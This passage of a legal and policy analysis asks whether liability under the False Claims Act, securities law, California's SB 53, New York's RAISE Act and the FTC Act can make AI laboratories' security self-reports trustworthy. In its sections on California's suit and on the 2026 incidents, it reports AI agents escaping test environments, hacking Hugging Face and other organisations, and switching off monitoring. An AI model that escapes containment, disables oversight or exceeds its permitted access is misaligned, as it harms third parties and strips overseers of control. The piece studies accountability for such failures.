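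OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing. Section 11 does not apply to OpenAI until it lists, but Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a) apply whenever it sells shares privately. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, have traded for more than twenty years. Rule 10b-5 covers what Alphabet tells the market about Google's models, and Section 11 applies only when Alphabet registers new securities.

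### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies whether or not a company has sold anything. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Its strictest duties are for "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a large company can therefore qualify.

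SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and to review it every year. The framework must cover the company's security practices for unreleased model weights, including how it prevents outsiders or its own staff from altering or copying them. SB 53 was the first of the laws discussed here to make a laboratory describe its weight security in public. The developer may leave out details that would endanger its security or reveal trade secrets. This exception is sensible, but the details that would help an attacker are often the ones a reader needs to check the developer's claims.

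SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements. For all developers, the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk from their models and how they manage it. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The statute excuses a false or misleading statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who says the weights are safe, and sincerely believes it, but has never asked the security team has acted in good faith but may still have been unreasonable. Under the FCA, she would be liable only if her failure to ask amounted to recklessness or deliberate ignorance.

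The statute requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model and used it without killing or injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state. It still could not make false statements about the theft, and it might have to tell investors.

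A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. In late 2025 his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, but mainly under older law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The suit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing dangerous models without enough safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*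 (2026).

One of the state's two claims is public nuisance, which concerns the danger rather than anything OpenAI wrote. The other uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. To win on this point, he has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that it meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said.

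The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's $1 million. But a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and a court to order changes.

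Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. He based that figure on what OpenAI had told his office about losing control of agents during tests, and the incidents were not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. He also cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

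OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had found, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about the nuisance claim, since Anthropic's models had also got into other companies' systems. It answers the deception claim less well, because that claim depends on what OpenAI itself had told the public. No court has ruled on either claim.

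At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to users. Florida's suit also accuses the company of deceptive practices and of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the state attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. These cases concern the product rather than the security of the model weights, but a ruling on what counts as a misleading safety promise could also affect cases about security claims.

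### New York and the audit laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires the largest developers to publish how they manage serious risks, including how they use cybersecurity to protect their models. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

California has also passed two laws on independent audits. SB 813 establishes a framework for auditors to assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Illinois has an audit law too.

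An audit could make a laboratory's later statements riskier. If a laboratory received a critical audit and left an optimistic sentence in its framework, it would struggle to show good faith, like MORSECORP after its consultant's report. The auditor's report might also give investors or an agency something more definite to rely on than the company's own description.

### The Federal Trade Commission

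The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices in most industries. It must show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices, but it does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

The FTC has often used this power against companies that exaggerated their security. In 2025 it accused the web host GoDaddy of misleading customers about how well it protected them. GoDaddy agreed to an order requiring it to set up a proper security programme and have an outside assessor check it regularly. It did not pay a fine, because the FTC generally cannot obtain one for a first deception of this kind. A company that breaks such an order can owe up to $53,088 per violation.

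Reuters reported in September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Such inquiries often end without a case.

### Two claims about who can reach the weights

Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among the stricter protections it introduced in May 2025. OpenAI wrote in a June 2024 description of its research infrastructure that it required more than one person's approval before granting access to the storage that held research models' weights. Nothing suggests that either claim was false, but they make a good test because an engineer could check them.

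A court would begin with the wording. OpenAI's claim is about granting access, so an employee who already had approval could open the storage alone without making the claim false. The claim also covers only research models. Anthropic's shorter claim is less clear. It could mean that a second person must approve every use of the weights, or only that two people must approve an employee's permission to use them. Under *SuperValu*, what Anthropic believed its claim meant would matter more than an interpretation its lawyers thought of later.

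Suppose that a dozen engineers at either company could access the model weights without anyone else's approval, and that the head of security knew this when the company published its claim.

Under the FCA, a relator would need to link the claim on the web page to federal money, for example through a bid in which the company repeated it. The Defense Department might well consider the claim important, for the reasons given above, but a lawyer would want a contract term or an official's email to prove that. If the company had sold only one-dollar licences, the damages would be tiny unless a court accepted the argument from *Bornstein*.

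Investors would have a better case. A laboratory's weights are among its most valuable assets, and a rival with a copy could offer much the same service without paying to train a model. *SolarWinds* suggests that writing the page for a general audience would not protect the company. The head of security's knowledge would help prove scienter, particularly if that person had approved the page. OpenAI's investors could not use Section 11, and Anthropic's could use it only if the false claim, or something that depended on it, was also in the registration statement.

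SB 53 covers both companies, and a claim about protecting weights from theft is arguably a statement about managing catastrophic risk. But both companies published their claims before the law took effect. Bonta would have to argue that a company makes a statement again by leaving it on its website, or find the same claim in a newer document, such as the framework the law requires. The good-faith exception would not help a company whose head of security knew the claim was false.

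The FTC would have more trouble proving materiality. Someone who pays for a chatbot to plan holidays probably does not choose it for the security of its weights. A bank that builds its own products on the model might, because a thief could study the stolen copy to find ways to attack those products. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta could seek penalties without proving that any particular customer cared, but he would still have to show that the statement was likely to deceive the public.

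### The legal routes compared

| Law | Who is bound | Statements covered | Who can sue | Maximum | Action so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Anyone who receives federal money or causes a false claim for it | False claims and statements material to payment | Justice Department, relators | Three times the loss, plus $14,308 to $28,619 per claim | No laboratory among the 18 cyber-fraud settlements |
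| Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a) | Companies that sell securities, public or private, and their executives | Material falsehoods and half-truths | SEC; investors under Rule 10b-5 | Investors' losses; SEC penalties and return of profits | Alphabet paid investors $350 million over Google+ |
| Section 11 | Companies that sell registered securities, their directors and underwriters | Material errors and misleading omissions in the registration statement | Buyers of the registered securities | Buyers' losses, up to the offering price | No ruling on a laboratory's weight security |
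| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most advanced models | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk; large developers' compliance with their frameworks | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | California based its OpenAI suit on other laws |
| Unfair Competition Law (California) | Businesses generally | Statements likely to deceive the public | Attorney general and other public prosecutors; people who lost money, for restitution or an injunction | $2,500 per violation, plus restitution | Suit against OpenAI, November 2026 |
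| RAISE Act (New York) | The largest developers | False statements in required safety disclosures | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FTC Act | Most businesses | Statements likely to mislead customers on a point that affects their choices | FTC | Usually an order; $53,088 per violation of the order | Inquiry into laboratories, 2026 |

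## Whether liability would make AI laboratories' self-reports trustworthy

Most readers cannot verify a laboratory's statement that two people must approve all access to its model weights. Customers and investors cannot inspect the permissions on its servers, and a laboratory with no such rule could publish the same statement.

Liability discourages a laboratory from claiming to have a rule that it doesn't have, because it may have to pay if it knows the claim is false. A laboratory that does have the rule can publish the claim at little risk. If liability deters enough dishonest laboratories, readers can trust the claim more than they could if lying carried no penalty.

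Someone must be able to expose a laboratory's lies, and its own engineers are well placed to do so. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests whistleblowing as a remedy for secrecy in AI, because whistleblowers have helped to uncover wrongdoing at companies that knew far more than outsiders did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also favours whistleblowers, but notes that the law generally protects them less well in the private sector, which builds most of the leading models.

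An insider could also report a false claim about the security of model weights before anyone copied them, because the Justice Department has recovered money from contractors that suffered no breach. Early warning from such a relator is especially valuable because a laboratory cannot make stolen weights useless by replacing them, as it can with a password.

Fina and Suzor argue for this kind of liability where companies sell AI to the government. They doubt that such cases would be easy to prove, but they expect the FCA to be "essential" while agencies learn to oversee the technology. They also describe AI contracts as a "new frontier" for lawyers who bring qui tam suits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) extends the argument to laboratories' voluntary promises, arguing that the law can already enforce some of them and that good documentation lowers a responsible developer's risk of liability.

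### When lying does not pay

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh the gain from an offence against the likely punishment. On this view, a lie does not pay if:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the lie

A penalty of *m* times the gain deters only if the chance of being caught is greater than 1/*m*. That chance must be above one half if the penalty is twice the gain, and above one third if it is three times the gain.

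Suppose a false security claim earns a laboratory an extra $10 million and the penalty is $30 million. If the chance of being caught is 25 percent, the expected penalty is $7.5 million, which is less than the laboratory gains by lying. A 40 percent chance raises the expected penalty to $12 million, which is more than the gain.

The FCA triples the government's loss, which may be much smaller than the company's gain. Suppose a laboratory saves $20 million by not rebuilding its access controls, and the agency that uses its model loses $5 million in value. Triple damages are $15 million, so the laboratory still gains $5 million even if it is certain to be caught. Most contractors have settled for about double the estimated loss, which would raise the laboratory's gain to about $10 million.

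SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million is tiny for a leading laboratory. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, according to thezvi, a newsletter about AI. At that rate, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue, or a little over an hour of operating profit. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly, but even that would have been only about 80 minutes of revenue. If a false statement gained a laboratory $100 million (another assumed figure), the attorney general would have to prove more than 100 separate violations to make the lie unprofitable, even if he were certain to catch it.

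An investor suit is a much larger threat. In the earlier example of an error in Anthropic's registration statement, buyers in the offering could claim about $12.7 billion, which is about ten weeks of the company's revenue or nearly seven quarters of its operating profit. A penalty that size would deter a laboratory that stood to gain $100 million from a false report if the chance of paying it was above 0.8 percent. But companies usually settle for far less than the maximum. If the laboratory expected to pay $350 million, the amount Alphabet paid over Google+, the chance would have to be above 29 percent.

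Comparing a penalty with a company's revenue shows whether the company would notice the penalty, but not how much it would gain from lying. The comparison also ignores the difference between executives and shareholders. An executive who approves a false statement may receive a bonus this year, while the shareholders pay the penalty later. Being caught can have other consequences too. According to NDTV, Anthropic warned investors that employees who joined because of its safety commitments might lose trust in its leadership if they thought it was not keeping those commitments. For a company that competes for a few thousand researchers, losing some of them may be worse than a $1 million penalty.

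### The safest wording

Liability may also change how honest laboratories write. A lawsuit over self-driving cars shows why. After a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, investors sued Cruise and its parent company, General Motors. Cruise had called its cars "fully driverless" and claimed they had "Level 4" autonomy. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) reports that the judge let the investors proceed over "Level 4" but not over "fully driverless". An engineering standard defines Level 4, so the court could compare the cars with the definition. Investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

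Pao and his co-authors, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise AI companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public. They also warn that words such as "all", "every" and "fully" can turn a general message into a testable claim. Cooley (2026) describes another decision in which claims based on statements with technical terms survived a motion to dismiss, while those based on plain English versions did not. It also discusses a suit against GitLab, a software company, in which phrases such as "we believe" helped the defendant.

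This is sensible legal advice, but a laboratory that followed it would publish less useful reports. If a laboratory claims to meet Security Level 3, one of five levels in a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, an engineer learns roughly what kind of attacker it expects to stop. If the laboratory claimed only "strong, layered controls", it would be safer from lawsuits, but the engineer would learn almost nothing.

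The Daily Journal warns that vague or grandiose statements about AI can also lead to fraud suits. But in the case it describes, against the logistics company GigaCloud, the investors had identified specific statements and had information from nine former employees. Customers probably give laboratories a stronger reason to be specific than the risk of such suits does. SolarWinds published specific assurances because its customers kept asking about security, and a bank that builds products on an AI model may insist on the same.

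Legislators can deal with vagueness more directly by prescribing what a company must state. A defence contractor, for example, must enter a self-assessment score in the database and cannot substitute a word like "robust". SB 53 does this in part by requiring a developer's framework to include a passage on securing unreleased model weights, according to Latham & Watkins. But the law prescribes only the topic, so a developer could fill the passage with generalities.

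Regulators could instead ask every laboratory the same factual questions, such as how many people can copy the weights without anyone else's approval, when an outside team last tried to steal them, and whether it succeeded. Laboratories could give the sensitive answers in confidence, and those answers would still help to keep their public statements honest. After the Cruise accident, the company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it had to give regulators a full account. The judge compared the two, and the differences helped the investors show both falsity and scienter. Somebody would have to revise the questions regularly as attackers change their methods.

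### Accurate reports of weak security

The rules against false statements require a laboratory's report to be accurate, but they do not require the security it describes to be adequate. A laboratory that truthfully reported that any of its engineers could copy its model weights to a portable drive would not violate them.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, has described SB 53 similarly. He said that a company basically has to choose its own safety plan and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

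Liability for broken promises can also lead a company to promise less. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that laboratories write their own commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and can revise them alone, while competition pushes laboratories towards weaker commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. About a week later the company announced that the standard was in effect. Because Anthropic published the change, it would be hard to call the announcement false, but a reader who knew only the older version would have overestimated the protection.

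The best reply is that other people can act on accurate bad news. The Defense Department can buy from another laboratory, investors can pay less for the shares, and legislators can see that they need a stricter law. These responses depend on honest reports, so accuracy is worth having even without a minimum standard.

This reply works best when the reader bears the risk. An agency that stores its files with a contractor has good reason to care whether the contractor protects them. But if a criminal group stole a model and used it to attack hospitals, most of the victims would be neither customers nor shareholders of the laboratory. Even if customers had read an honest report of weak security, they might have kept using the model because it was cheap and good.

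Only a minimum standard protects people in that position. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that SB 53 should go further, after lobbying against the bill the year before. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors, but the proposal could still be a good one even if it serves OpenAI's interests.

### Disputes over kept commitments

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about how to interpret a laboratory's own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classed it as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level, in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

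OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that it had to use the safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this in tests. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

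OpenAI had also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. OpenAI wrote the commitment, interpreted it, chose the tests and decided that the model had passed. Its interpretation may have been sincere, but outsiders had no independent result to compare it with.

SB 53 could apply here even if OpenAI did not lie. According to the California Legislature, it also penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and the good-faith exception concerns false statements. A court would have to decide what the framework required. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule for frameworks would give laboratories a reason to write them clearly. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and when it sued OpenAI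 nine months later, it relied on other laws.

Google faced a similar accusation in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians alleged it had broken a pledge from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety report only weeks later. Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments. A court could not easily settle the dispute, because the pledge was voluntary and did not set a clear deadline.

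### What a laboratory doesn't know

A laboratory can honestly make a false report. If a thief copies its weights without leaving a trace, the laboratory may keep telling investors that it knows of no theft. The FCA and Rule 10b-5 do not punish that statement unless the laboratory was at least reckless.

Even if liability deterred every deliberate lie, some reports would still be false because some laboratories don't know about a theft. Suppose thieves have stolen the weights of 10 out of 100 laboratories, and only 4 of the 10 know. Without liability, all 100 claim that nobody has stolen their weights, and 10 percent of the claims are false. With liability, the 4 that know drop the claim, but 6 of the remaining 96 claims, or about 6 percent, are still false.

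The Hugging Face attack involved this kind of ignorance. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it kept its test sessions under strict control and constant oversight.

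The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment. The difference could decide a fraud claim, because an executive who ignored the signs while repeating the assurance may have been reckless, while one whose staff missed them may have made an honest mistake. State attorneys general had raised a related concern in August, when their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quoted a report that OpenAI's tests generated so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. If so, the company may have missed the signs because it had too few people or tools to look for them.

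OpenAI told the Associated Press that since the attack it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, but this does not show whether its earlier assurances were accurate.

Stricter liability that covers even honest errors, as Section 11's does, would give companies a reason to check their claims before making them. But checking will not catch every intruder. A laboratory that has to pay for errors it could not have avoided will probably stop making such claims, and readers will lose the accurate reports along with the mistaken ones. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith seems a fair compromise.

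### Enforcers with other interests

The Defense Department buys models from the laboratories that the Justice Department would have to sue. A case over false security claims could embarrass the officials who chose the supplier and interrupt a service they need. Officials can also drop a case, as the SEC did with SolarWinds, or ask a court to dismiss a relator's suit.

The Trump administration has shown little interest in binding rules for laboratories. In 2025 the president signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, and in September 2026 he and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An administration could also misuse the FCA or securities law to retaliate against a laboratory. If the government opened an FCA investigation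 into Anthropic during the company's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude, many people would suspect retaliation, even if the evidence was good.

California sued OpenAI despite having its own financial interest in AI companies. AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. About half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

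That suit supports the main reply to worries about official discretion, which is that no single official controls all the cases. State attorneys general from both parties have pressed Congress to regulate the largest AI developers. Investors and relators can sue as well, so a laboratory on good terms with Washington still has to consider suits by others.

When many parties can enforce the law, somebody will probably pursue an obvious and expensive lie. Smaller lies may go unpunished for years because nobody has the time or a reason to sue, so the absence of a lawsuit is weak evidence that a report is true.

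### Silence and the incidents of 2026

A laboratory that publishes nothing about an incident usually makes no false statement. A duty to disclose the incident has to come from another rule, unless the omission makes something else the laboratory said a half-truth.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to state investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and OpenAI may still have been reviewing others. The gap alone would not make its statements false unless it had presented the 27 as a complete list. Outside researchers had found fewer incidents than OpenAI admitted to the state, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), so the public could not have worked out the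 full number without the company's help.

The timing of disclosure has also varied:

- **The attack on Hugging Face.** It took place on 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, and OpenAI announced this the next day.
- **The Australian Medicare portal.** OpenAI learned in August that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It told the Australian government on 10 September.
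- **Anthropic's tests.** On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests. The breaches dated back to April.

The public first heard about the Hugging Face breach from Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced its part in the attack quickly once it knew. A stricter law against false statements would not have led OpenAI to disclose the breach first, because it did not yet know what to disclose, but better monitoring might have.

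The Medicare case is a clearer example of delay. Australia learned of the access at least ten days after OpenAI did, and perhaps about forty. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to find out what its agents had done, but a government that runs a health system would want to start its own investigation immediately. Anthropic disclosed its incidents more than three months after the earliest breach, although the time between discovery and disclosure is a fairer measure.

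SB 53 imposes only a narrow duty to report. According to Goodwin (2025), loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack apparently caused neither. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That category might cover some of OpenAI's incidents, but lawyers could dispute whether the increase in risk was material. According to the State Assembly's analysis, legislators limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

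California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so even a reported incident may stay secret. The exemption protects details that could help an attacker, but it also prevents customers and investors from reading the reports.

From January 2027, New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. The SEC's four-day rule now applies to Anthropic but not to OpenAI, which has not listed its shares. The rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or information, so it may not cover an attack by the company's agents on others.

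In theory, companies might disclose bad news even without a duty to, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers. If customers know that a company has a test result, and the company can't lie about it, they will assume that silence means a bad result. A company with a fairly good result then has a reason to publish it. That makes the remaining silent companies look worse, so more of them publish, until nearly all have.

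Liability discourages lying, which is one of the conditions for customer pressure to make laboratories disclose facts about their security. But customers usually don't know whether a laboratory has had an incident, so they can't tell whether a laboratory that says nothing is hiding one. They can know, however, that every laboratory has an answer to some questions, such as how many people can copy the model weights. Customer pressure should therefore work better for routine security facts than for incidents.

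Liability could also discourage voluntary disclosure. California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures for its complaint, and a competitor's lawyers may conclude that OpenAI should have published less. One remedy would be to reduce the penalty for a laboratory that reports an incident promptly, as the FCA does for contractors that report themselves. But unless reporting is mandatory, a laboratory that expects nobody to find out about an incident still does better by not reporting it.

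California's investigation shows how hard it can be to obtain the information afterwards. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state is right, a subpoena is much less useful to investigators than a witness who knows which documents to ask for.

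### Liability with and without an outside assessor

An outside assessor can ask for those documents before anyone has sued. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts get secure access to laboratories' confidential information and check the laboratories' safety and security claims. It also proposes that auditors compare a laboratory's practices with regulations and the industry's best practice. Without that comparison, an auditor could approve a laboratory that claimed very little, as long as its claims were true.

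Assessors would also strengthen deterrence by making lies more likely to be exposed. If an insider had a 20 percent chance of exposing a given lie and an assessor had an independent 50 percent chance, the lie would be exposed 60 percent of the time, because neither would expose it in the other 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5).

| Who might expose the lie | Chance (assumed) | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
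|---|---|---|
| Insider only | 20% | More than 5 |
| Assessor only | 50% | More than 2 |
| Insider and assessor | 60% | More than 1.67 |

On these figures, a penalty of three times the gain would not deter a laboratory that feared exposure only by its own staff, but it would easily deter one that also expected an assessor. Raising the chance of exposure may be more practical than raising the penalty, since Congress is unlikely to increase damages from triple to quintuple.

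Without an assessor, liability mainly discourages lies that an employee is likely to know about and report. It does little about weak security or honest mistakes. An assessor can find a badly protected server that nobody at the laboratory had noticed, and can report that security falls short of a reasonable standard even when the laboratory has described it truthfully. If officials prescribe the questions, an assessor can also reject a vague answer.

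Assessors still need laboratories to be liable for lying to them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for advanced AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the laboratory, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, an assessor has to rely partly on what the laboratory chooses to show. If lying to the assessor carries no penalty, a laboratory can hide a bad test result and then advertise the clean report.

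To keep auditors from going easy on the laboratories that pay them, Brundage and colleagues suggest rules against shopping for a lenient auditor and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Liability for auditors would also help, as long as it punished those who knew of a problem or carelessly overlooked it, but not those who missed something a competent expert would also have missed.

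Existing law does not generally give readers this combination. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose the part outside evaluators played, "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so it can satisfy the rule without hiring any. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, whereas a condition in federal contracts could apply to every laboratory that wanted the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audits into government purchasing, with especially strong requirements for defence and health.

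Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Between audits, the laboratory is often the only party that knows about a change. If it removes a security control but keeps quoting last month's report, liability gives it a reason to correct the claim before the next audit.
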